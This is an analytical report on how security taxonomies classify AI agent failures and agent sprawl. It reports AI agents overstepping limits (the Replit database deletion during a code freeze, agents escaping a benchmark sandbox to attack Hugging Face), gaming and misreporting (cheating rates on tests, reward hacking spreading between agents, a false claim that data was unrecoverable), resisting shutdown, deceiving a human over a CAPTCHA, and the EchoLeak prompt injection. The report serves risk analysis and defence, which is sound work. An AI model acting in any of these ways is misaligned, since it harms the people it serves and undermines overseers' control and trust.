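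The bill can grow much faster than the number of steps, because the harness usually resends the whole context to the model at each step. If every step adds *k* tokens, the model processes about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in *n* steps. At 1,000 tokens per step, 10 steps require 55,000 tokens and 100 steps require about 5 million, or 92 times as many. Developers can reduce the bill by removing old steps from the context, and many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

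OWASP's threats document treats resource overload mainly as an attack. Its category T4 covers attackers who "deliberately exhaust" an agent's computing power, memory or outside services, and an attacker starts all four of the category's scenarios. OWASP also describes a "reflection loop trap", in which an agent analyses its own work endlessly, but classifies it under goal manipulation (T6) and has an attacker trigger it.

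The document's explanation of the danger applies equally well to accidents. OWASP argues that agents are especially vulnerable because they can schedule tasks and start new processes without direct human oversight. A slow bank could therefore drive up costs in the same way as a hostile message. Cohen also sees the same damage in both cases and recommends the same controls, including budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, and circuit breakers that halt abnormal use.

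These controls protect the computing budget better than they protect the business. The eleven payment calls would cost very little to run, but ten were mistaken payments worth £42,000 in total. A limit of 50 steps would have allowed all eleven.

### Misaligned behaviour and hallucination

The category for misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) covers the other three routes. OWASP defines it as harmful or disallowed action by an agent that uses deceptive reasoning or misinterprets its goals. The disputed timber invoice and the split payment therefore both fall under T7, even though only the split payment broke a known rule.

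OWASP's scenarios are mostly about rule-breaking. In one, a trading agent puts its profit targets above regulations. In another, an agent prevents its own shutdown. In a third, an agent falsely claims to have a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. OWASP also includes a military drone that "reportedly" treated an abort command as an obstacle to its mission. The US Air Force officer who told that story later described it as a thought experiment.

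OWASP distinguishes misaligned behaviour (T7) from hallucination because it treats T7 as a product of reasoning, but it concedes that the two overlap. In the same passage, it attributes some misaligned behaviour to "destructive reasoning". Its definition of cascading hallucination attacks (T5) also gives destructive reasoning as a possible result of false information. OWASP does not define the phrase in either place.

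The two statements are compatible if T7 and hallucination can describe different steps in one event. Suppose the furniture maker's agent invents a rule that allows split payments in an emergency, then reasons correctly from that rule and splits the £15,000 invoice. The invented rule is a hallucination, but the agent reached the harmful plan by reasoning. A company recording this event would need both labels, and would have to see the agent's reasoning to know that both applied.

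A model's reasoning sometimes shows that no hallucination was involved. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or took an explicitly prohibited action. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Another model read each record of reasoning and actions and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

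GPT-5.6 Sol expressed concern about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Neither model misunderstood the rules, so these cases fit T7 much better than hallucination. A company that kept only a log of payments could not tell the two apart. AISI has argued that models could become harder to monitor.

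### Rogue agents that nobody compromised

The agentic Top 10 includes a category for rogue agents (ASI10), but summaries differ on whether someone must have tampered with the agent. Palo Alto Networks describes "compromised or malicious agents" that depart from their intended goals and act as insider threats. TechRepublic describes the agents as "compromised or misaligned".

The difference between "malicious" and "misaligned" matters to a company deciding whether the category applies. A malicious agent is usually one that somebody built or sent to do harm, so a company that trusts its suppliers and controls access well might conclude that it has none. It could not rule out misaligned agents as easily, because an agent can become misaligned during ordinary work.

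Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who lead the OWASP project, use the broader meaning of ASI10, which they associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a database although no attacker had compromised the agent, so the narrower summary would exclude this case.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes rogue agents both with and without an attacker involved. In one example, an agent keeps stealing data after the company has removed the poisoned source that first misled it. In another, an agent deletes backups because that is the most effective way to cut costs. The category makes most sense if it describes an agent that has departed from its purpose, whatever the cause. On this reading, an agent can go rogue because of a goal hijack (ASI01) or a badly chosen target.

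OWASP's threats document uses "rogue" more narrowly than ASI10 does. Its category for rogue agents in multi-agent systems (T13) covers agents that an adversary has introduced or that come from compromised components. An agent that deletes backups to save money would fall under T7 instead. A company that replaced T13 with ASI10 in its risk register because the names match would therefore broaden the category without noticing.

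### A taxonomy built from observed runs

OWASP's lists depend heavily on experts' judgements about what could go wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) based MAST, the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, on 150 traces, which are step-by-step records of agents' messages and actions. They used grounded theory, which means they derived the categories from the traces instead of choosing them in advance. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems with a system's specification, with coordination between agents, and with the checking of results.

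The researchers then tested whether different people would classify the same trace in the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.88. The researchers then used a language model, which had a kappa of 0.77 against the humans, to label a much larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

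Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the model's accuracy against human experts was 94%. This is consistent with a kappa of 0.77 if chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. That level of chance agreement is plausible because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so an annotator who always answered "absent" would often be correct.

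The three most common failures were:

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats work that it has already done | 15.7% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's reasoning points to one action, but it takes another | 13.2% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise that it should stop | 12.4% |

Repeated steps and missed stopping conditions together made up 28% of the failures. Loops are therefore among the most common problems in MAST, but OWASP's agentic Top 10 has no category for them unless they spread. OWASP's ranking may still be right, because a loop may only waste money, while a single hijacked agent could empty a bank account. The runs that Cemri and colleagues studied also had no attackers, so hijacking could not appear among the failures.

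The exact shares are also dated, because the models were from 2025 or earlier, and they depend on how the systems were designed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a later taxonomy for agents that keep separate contexts and work for different parties. It omits MAST's step repetition category on the grounds that such repetition requires a shared process. The furniture maker's agent shows that one agent with its own context can still repeat a payment, so the missing category is not evidence that a company's agents cannot loop.

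Loops also occur outside research systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 failures in deployed agents, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets.

MAST has no failure mode for gaming a task, probably because the researchers were studying why systems failed, and a successful shortcut can make a task look complete. The penny payments would reduce the overdue count to zero, so a study that relied on the dashboard would record a success.

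Reports from users give a different impression of which problems are common. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, and some reports received several labels. The project rated 3.4% as severe and 40.7% as negligible. It has not verified the reports. Its published sources, such as GitHub and Hacker News, are places where programmers complain about coding agents, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in other work, such as accounting.

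### How often current agents cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task or completing it through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents do this in ordinary tasks. The test's score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way and keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

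Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

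| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Differences near the top of the table are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

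An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. If the furniture maker's work resembled that one scenario, the model could cheat often despite its low average. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are more useful to a company with a particular task.

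A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to attack. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, although they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company therefore has to test for the two risks separately. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

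AI agents that cheat in a test can harm people outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. For OpenAI, this was runaway action with no outside attacker, but Hugging Face's security team faced an intrusion, which it could have recorded using a catalogue of attack techniques such as MITRE's ATT&CK.

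### Cheating after a warning, and by example

An agent may take a shortcut simply because it has no rule against it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested this explanation by running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. In the baseline condition, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the web for published solutions and reading the answer from the test system's files.

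One set of instructions told the models to solve each challenge "legitimately" and not to search the internet for the answer. A stricter set listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% at baseline to 8.5%. The lack of explicit rules therefore seems to explain much of the baseline cheating, and a company can prevent many shortcuts by explicitly prohibiting them.

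The remaining cheating is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often after a warning. Some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system. Of the four routes, cheating that had been a shortcut became pursuit of a goal against instructions once the instructions prohibited it. OWASP would label both T7, so a company that recorded only that label could not tell whether its warnings had worked.

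Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

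The behaviour also carried over to new tasks. Agents received a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

OWASP's closest scenario is an "infectious backdoor" under T13, in which one compromised agent passes malicious logic to others, but cheating could spread among Vaid's agents without any such compromise. The cascading failures category (ASI08) fits better because it includes faults that start by accident. Its usual remedy is to check an agent's output before another agent acts on it. In Vaid's experiments, however, a rejected cheat could still spread because other agents could see it, so a company would also have to remove rejected work from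 the records its agents share.

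## How do the taxonomies classify agent sprawl?

None of the ten schemes has a separate category for agent sprawl or for runaway action. The term "agent sprawl" comes from IT management and the trade press rather than from security researchers.

### From software sprawl to agent sprawl

IT departments complained about sprawl before they had agents. Once companies could rent software over the internet (software as a service, or SaaS), a sales team could subscribe to a product without asking anyone, and many companies ended up paying for overlapping products that nobody had listed. IBM's *AI agent sprawl* names "app sprawl" and "AI sprawl" as forerunners, and Chase (2026), in *Cloud sprawl taught organizations a lesson*, makes a similar comparison with cloud computing. A forgotten agent can do more harm than a forgotten subscription, which mostly wastes money, because the agent can keep reading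 email and making payments.

The research firm Gartner (2025) listed agent sprawl in September 2025 among several concerns holding back autonomous agents. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) devoted an announcement to it, predicting that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner did not explain what it counts as an agent. In July, Gartner (2026) applied the term to sales departments, where it expects agents to outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028. It also expects fewer than 40% of salespeople to say that agents have made them more productive.

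Gartner also announced in April that 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents, a figure that IBM repeats. It probably comes from Gartner's survey of 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025, in which 13% *strongly* agreed that they had the right structures. If so, the figure excludes those who agreed less strongly, and it is well over a year old.

Definitions of sprawl differ in emphasis. Mousicos (2026), in *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps*, describes sprawl as an uncontrolled accumulation of agents that different teams build without central governance. In TechRadar's *How to solve agent sprawl*, Derek Thompson of the software company Workato stresses poor coordination between departments that use different models and rules, so a company with a complete list of its agents could still have sprawl in this sense.

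These accounts and the related surveys describe five problems, which can occur separately:

- **Unknown agents.** The IT and security teams do not know that an agent exists.
- **No named owner.** Nobody has the job of answering for the agent or switching it off.
- **Duplicated function.** Two teams build agents for the same work without realising it.
- **Credentials that outlive their purpose.** An agent keeps its access after its work has ended. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security research, calls the accumulated result "retirement debt".
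- **Cost.** The company pays for agents it does not need, and for software to monitor them.

### Which entries catch part of it

Threat lists classify faults in an application or a group of linked agents, whereas sprawl concerns all the agents a company runs. An engineer using such a list starts with a known system, so agents that nobody knows about go unexamined. Advice on using the lists does mention inventory. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* makes visibility across all agents, tools and identities the first of four steps for dealing with OWASP's ten risks, but treats it as a control rather than a risk.

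| Part of sprawl | Closest entries | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown agents | None in the threat lists | Everything |
| No named owner | T8; the six agencies' accountability risks | How many agents lack an owner |
| Duplicated function | None | Everything |
| Credentials that outlive their purpose | ASI03; T9; the six agencies' privilege risks | The fact that the agent's work has ended |
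| Cost | OWASP's unbounded consumption | Many agents that each use a normal amount |

ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) covers credentials that let an agent act far beyond its intended scope. The forgotten copy of the furniture maker's accounts-payable agent would fit only once a thief used its access to the bank, because until then there is only an opportunity for abuse. OWASP's excessive agency category applies even before a theft, because an agent whose task has ended needs no permissions.

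T8 (repudiation and untraceability) applies when nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. The copy may keep excellent logs, but nobody at the company knows they exist. T9 (identity spoofing) covers attackers who pose as a user or an agent. A thief with the copy's credentials would look to the bank like an authorised agent, so T9 describes the theft well, but it doesn't cover the months of neglect that made the theft easy.

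The conditions for T8 and T9 seem common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Aembit, an identity-management company. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for their agents, 31% let agents act under a human user's identity, and only 36% gave agents their own identities. When an agent and an employee share an account, the log shows one name for both, and the company cannot cut off the agent without also locking out the employee.

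The six-agency guidance covers the copy's access to the bank under privilege risks and its missing owner under accountability risks. CISA also lists accountability gaps among the new dangers from agents. The privilege and accountability categories don't distinguish a company with one badly managed agent from a company with 10,000.

### OWASP's maturity model

OWASP came closer to covering sprawl in June 2026 with its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, part of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes it, the model compares the kind of agent a company has deployed with how well the company governs it. There are six kinds of deployment:

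| Code | Deployment |
|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, which employees adopt without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that its vendor fully controls |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the company's data but cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up without writing code |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
| AT5 | A custom agent that the company builds and controls |

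Governance is rated from Level 0 to Level 3. At Level 0, the organisation does not recognise that agents bring distinct risks. At Level 1, it runs pilots without defined limits. At Level 2, it has formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions. At Level 3, it monitors agents continuously and can pause them. The organisation places each agent on the deployment scale and checks whether its governance is good enough. If not, it can either invest in better controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy.

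The model therefore addresses two parts of sprawl, unknown agents (AT0) and missing owners (Level 2). However, its example of a named owner is a chief AI officer, and one executive in charge of all AI is not the same as an owner for each agent. The levels do not mention duplicated agents, and neither of the two responses is to retire an agent.

AT0 also fits awkwardly with the other five codes, because they describe what an agent is and AT0 describes whether the company knows about it. The furniture maker's copy was AT5 when the contractor built it and is arguably AT0 now, though it has the same tools and bank access. A manager who assumed AT0 agents were the least advanced, and therefore the least dangerous, would be wrong about this one.

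Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the OWASP report, recommends short-lived credentials, which would be more useful against the forgotten copy. If the copy's access had expired every week unless a person renewed it, the copy would have lost access to the bank soon after the contractor left. Automatic renewal would have let it keep that access.

### A risk of its own, or a condition that worsens others?

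Max Goss, a Gartner analyst, says agent sprawl exposes organisations to "misinformation, oversharing and data loss". On this view, sprawl makes other risks more likely and more expensive, so a list that already contains those risks does not need a separate entry for it. If a company has *N* agents, each with a probability *p* of one harmful failure in a year, and the average failure costs *L*, its expected annual loss is *N* × *p* × *L*. Sprawl can increase all three. Duplicate agents add to *N*, forgotten agents miss updates that would have lowered *p*, and failures in agents with no owner take longer to stop, which raises *L*. If each doubled, the expected loss would be eight times as high.

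The forgotten copy can behave in this way. Suppose a fraudster's invoice reaches the mailbox that both agents read. The furniture maker has improved the official agent's defences since the trial, but the copy still has its old settings, so it pays the invoice. The failure is prompt injection, and sprawl made it more likely. Sprawl also makes the failure harder to investigate, because the official agent's log shows the invoice as rejected.

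A genuine invoice that both agents pay is harder to explain under this view. No attacker was involved, neither agent stated anything false, and each made one payment within its instructions. The company still paid twice because it had two agents doing one job. The bank could have prevented the loss by refusing duplicate payments, but the lack of that safeguard did not cause the second payment.

*Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl* (Edwards, 2026) presents sprawl as a risk in itself. The double payment supports that view, and so does the waste, because the company may be paying every month for the copy's computing and monitoring even if the copy never makes a payment.

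Most of the serious harm from sprawl probably comes through other failures, as Goss suggests, but sprawl still deserves its own line in a company's risk register because its remedies (finding agents, giving them owners, shutting them down) differ from those for injection or hallucination. The case for adding it to OWASP's Top 10 lists is weaker, because developers use those lists to check an application, and no check of the official agent would have revealed the copy.

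### What Gartner advises

Gartner recommends six steps against sprawl:

1. Set rules for who may build and share agents, and what they may connect to.
2. Build a central inventory that includes unapproved agents.
3. Give agents identities and permissions, review them, and retire redundant ones.
4. Control what information agents can reach, and keep it up to date.
5. Monitor agents' behaviour and correct those that exceed their scope.
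6. Train employees and help them share good practice.

The second and third steps would help most with the furniture maker's copy. An inventory based on asking each team would miss it, since nobody at the company knows it exists. Gartner suggests discovery tools, and the company could also ask its bank for a list of every active credential.

Goss warns against simply blocking agents, because employees who cannot do their work in approved tools will use unapproved ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that unknown agents tend to appear in the same scripting environments, AI platforms and SaaS products where employees build useful ones, so a review board that sees only formal proposals will miss them.

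### What companies report

Many of the statistics in circulation come from three 2026 surveys. TechInformed describes one by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) covers another by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software. The Cloud Security Alliance ran the third.

| Survey | Who paid | Respondents | Finding |
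|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, August | Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 47% have no automated, central inventory of all their agents |
| Splunk, October | Splunk | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries | 38% have no clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI |
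| Cloud Security Alliance, April | Token Security, which sells identity security for agents | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% discovered a previously unknown agent or workflow in the past year |

The Cloud Security Alliance announced that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but that 82% of respondents had discovered one during the year, so at least that agent was no longer unknown. The question also covered workflows, which may include simple automations that are not agents because no model chooses the tools. Half of the 82% (41% of all respondents) had made such a discovery more than once.

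EMA's 47% includes companies that have an inventory. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 18% of respondents kept one manually and 28% had only partial visibility. A manual list may be adequate for five agents. The other 53% had an automated inventory. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that only 21% kept a real-time registry, but a real-time registry is a stricter standard than an automated inventory, and only 40% of the organisations in that survey had agents in production.

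Figures on ownership vary even more. Splunk's 38% is about monitoring AI in general. When Baron asked who was mainly responsible for agents' identity and access, only 9% reported no clear owner, and the other answers were split among security (28%), engineering (21%), IT (19%) and others. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey asked about individual agents, and just 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of theirs had a defined owner, so a company can have a monitoring team and still have many agents without an owner.

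*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent caught in a loop that calls an internal system thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance problem and the security team sees what looks like an attack, so each team may investigate only part of the same incident.

In *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*, Gibson (2026) reports that 55% of Splunk's respondents could not control their AI spending. For 57%, monitoring data cost more than the systems being monitored. Neither figure separates the cost of sprawl from the cost of agents the company wanted.

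### Out-of-scope actions and abandoned pilots

In EMA's survey, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. Of all respondents, 36% caught the action before it did material harm and 29% reported a measurable impact. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would make it 19% of all respondents.

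The Cloud Security Alliance also reported 65%, but its figure is the share of organisations that had an agent-related incident in the past year. All of them reported some business impact, whereas more than half of EMA's 65% had only a near miss, so the matching percentages are a coincidence. An agent with an owner and an inventory number can also exceed its permissions, so out-of-scope action is not the same as sprawl.

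Both surveys show weaknesses in how companies retire agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. Companies were more careful at the start of an agent's life, when 59% clearly documented its purpose.

According to TechInformed's account of the survey question, 31% of respondents told EMA that most of their agent pilots that did not reach production had been paused, discontinued or abandoned. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* overstates this result as 31% of all agent pilots, and warns that many left live credentials behind. The figure is a share of companies and does not measure how many pilots failed.

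### How far to trust the surveys

The survey respondents were not a random sample of companies. EMA included only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, and 71% had their headquarters in North America. Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. For a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for EMA's 65% and 4 for the Cloud Security Alliance's 82%.

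The sponsors also sell remedies for the problems covered in the questions. Token Security co-wrote its questionnaire, though the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Their commercial interest affects which questions get asked and which results reach a headline, though it does not make the answers false. In Baron's summary, for example, 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" agents' actions from people's, but that figure includes everyone who did not choose "very clearly".

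A more basic limit of self-reports is that respondents can report only the agents they have found. A company that searches thoroughly will discover more unknown agents than one that never looks, so a company that discovers none in a year may have excellent control over its agents or no control at all. The surveys cannot measure how many agents remain hidden or whether that number is growing.

These survey figures are better evidence of how companies see themselves. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents claimed high visibility into their agents and 82% had discovered an agent they hadn't known about, so at least half reported both. The Alliance calls this misplaced confidence. That is probably true of some companies, but others may be confident because their new discovery tools work.

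Automatic counts avoid some of these problems. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that a Fortune 500 company switched on a discovery tool from the security firm CrowdStrike and found 18,000 agents, though it had approved only 300. This was one customer, and CrowdStrike's president used the example to launch a product. The two figures also may not be comparable. If the company had approved 300 products and the tool counted every running copy, thousands of the 18,000 could be approved software on employees' laptops.

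## How far do the taxonomies overlap when applied to the same incident?

Real incidents often have several main causes, whereas each of the furniture maker's failures had one, so they are a harder test of whether the taxonomies' categories are distinct. In one incident, someone attacked an assistant. In another, a coding agent destroyed data by itself, and in a third, an employee followed an agent's bad advice.

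### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential documents and follow the planted instructions. Its answer would then make the surrounding software send data outside the company.

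Sotiropoulos points out that Copilot leaked data using the victim's own permissions. Ordinary access controls would not have stopped this, because Copilot was working for the victim, who was allowed to read the documents. Sotiropoulos recommends checking the content that an agent reads, monitoring its use and separating duties. Here, separation could mean that an assistant that can read confidential files cannot also send anything outside the company.

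Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak therefore worked against a real product, but no one is known to have used it to steal data. Sotiropoulos and colleagues blur the difference between a working attack and an actual theft when they include EchoLeak in the "lived experience" of companies that adopted agents early. EchoLeak fits fully into a taxonomy of techniques, but a taxonomy of harms can record only the harm it could have caused.

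### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application in July 2025. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

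Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

Accounts of the cause differ. Sotiropoulos says the agent "hallucinated a self-generated maintenance task" and describes the database as Replit's own, although the data was Lemkin's. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had seen empty query results and panicked. That explanation is weak evidence, because a model generates an account of its past behaviour in the same way as it generates any other text. A log of the agent's commands would show what it did but not why.

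### The data leak at Meta

Many of the agents in the news in the summer of 2026 were being tested in laboratories. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to its test. An earlier incident, at Meta, is closer to how most companies use agents.

According to press reports from March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong. When the employee acted on it, engineers gained access for about two hours to company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

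Claw Times, a news site that summarised OWASP's round-up of incidents from early 2026, describes the same leak as "a privilege or configuration failure". This description leaves out the bad advice and the employee who followed it. Without misreading OWASP's agentic list, an analyst who had only this version would probably choose identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), while one who had the longer version would more likely choose human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09).

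### The three incidents in five schemes

Bold type in this table marks the placements OWASP published. The others are readings of the publishers' definitions, and another reader could reasonably place some incidents differently. OWASP's round-up also places the Meta leak in both Top 10s, but the Meta entries here are an independent reading.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | Replit deletion | Meta leak |
|---|---|---|---|
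| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; improper output handling | Excessive agency; misinformation | Misinformation; excessive agency; sensitive information disclosure |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | **Agent goal hijack (ASI01)** | **Rogue agents (ASI10)** | Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) |
| Microsoft's failure modes | Cross-domain prompt injection; goal hijacking | Hallucination; excessive agency | Hallucination |
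| Six-agency guidance | Behaviour risks; privilege risks | Behaviour risks; privilege risks | Behaviour risks; design and configuration risks |
| MIT causal axes | Human; intentional; after deployment | AI; intent disputed; after deployment | AI or human; unintentional; after deployment |

The first four schemes give the three incidents 22 labels in total, eight of them for EchoLeak. EchoLeak's labels are easy to reconcile because they describe successive parts of one attack. Prompt injection was the method, the hijacked goal was its effect on Copilot, improper output handling let the data out, and sensitive information disclosure was the result.

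The six agencies' scheme separates the incidents least. All three fall under behaviour risks, which cover both attacks and accidents. A company that counted incidents only by these categories could not tell that one of the three was an attack.

MIT's causal questions separate the attack from the accidents, but two of the classifications are debatable. In the Replit case, the deletion was intentional if the agent's goal was the maintenance task it had invented, since deletion was an expected result of that task. It was unintentional if the goal was Lemkin's. In the Meta case, the cause could be classified as either the AI that wrote the advice or the human who carried it out.

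### Why Replit fits several categories

The Replit deletion becomes easier to classify as a series of steps, if Sotiropoulos's account of the cause is correct:

1. **The agent invented a task.** Nobody had asked for maintenance, so this was hallucination. OWASP's LLM list covers it under misinformation.
2. **It ran a destructive command during a freeze.** This fits rogue agents (ASI10) because the agent departed from its instructions. It also fits tool misuse (ASI02), because the agent used a legitimate tool destructively.
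3. **The live database accepted the command.** The agent had more power than its task required at that point, which is excessive agency.
4. **It said that nobody could restore the data.** This was false information about the state of the system. If Lemkin had believed it and given up, human-agent trust exploitation would fit as well.

OWASP's choice of ASI10 emphasises the second step and the agent's behaviour afterwards, which Sotiropoulos describes as concealment. But the same presentation lists three causes of rogue agents: repeated injections, drifting behaviour and compromised components. A hallucinated task is none of these, though it could loosely be called drift. Sotiropoulos also puts "deceptive" in quotation marks on a slide that attributes hallucination partly to an emphasis on supplying answers. On that view, even the false report to Lemkin does not show that the agent meant to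 deceive.

OWASP also uses more than one category, since its threats document puts the deletion under supply chain attacks. That makes some sense from Lemkin's position, because the component that failed came from a supplier, but much less from the position of Replit, which was the supplier. The category also implies an attack, and no outsider had attacked Replit.

If an investigator could record only one category, excessive agency would be the safest choice, because nobody disputes that the agent was able to delete a live database during a freeze. The first label depends on the agent's reasoning, and "rogue" depends partly on whether the agent concealed anything. Excessive agency also points to the remedy Replit announced, since an agent confined to a development database could not have destroyed Lemkin's live data, whatever it believed.

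### What a crosswalk matches

A company that uses two taxonomies can compare them with a crosswalk, a table that matches their categories. The appendix to OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10 is a crosswalk that covers nine frameworks. Invicti reports that the appendix replaces the links that used to follow each entry and states which version of each framework OWASP used. For a catalogue that changes every month, such as MITRE ATLAS, a company can use the version to see what OWASP compared, but it still has to check anything MITRE has added since.

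The nine frameworks contain different kinds of things, so a match doesn't always mean that two categories are equivalent.

| Frameworks | What they contain | What a match can tell a company |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK | Attack techniques | How an attacker could exploit the risk |
| MITRE CWE | Types of weakness in software and hardware | Which underlying flaw may be present |
| NIST AI 600-1, OWASP's agentic Top 10 and OWASP's data-security list | Risks | Where another list discusses a similar problem |
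| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Management activities and safeguards | What the company could do about the risk |
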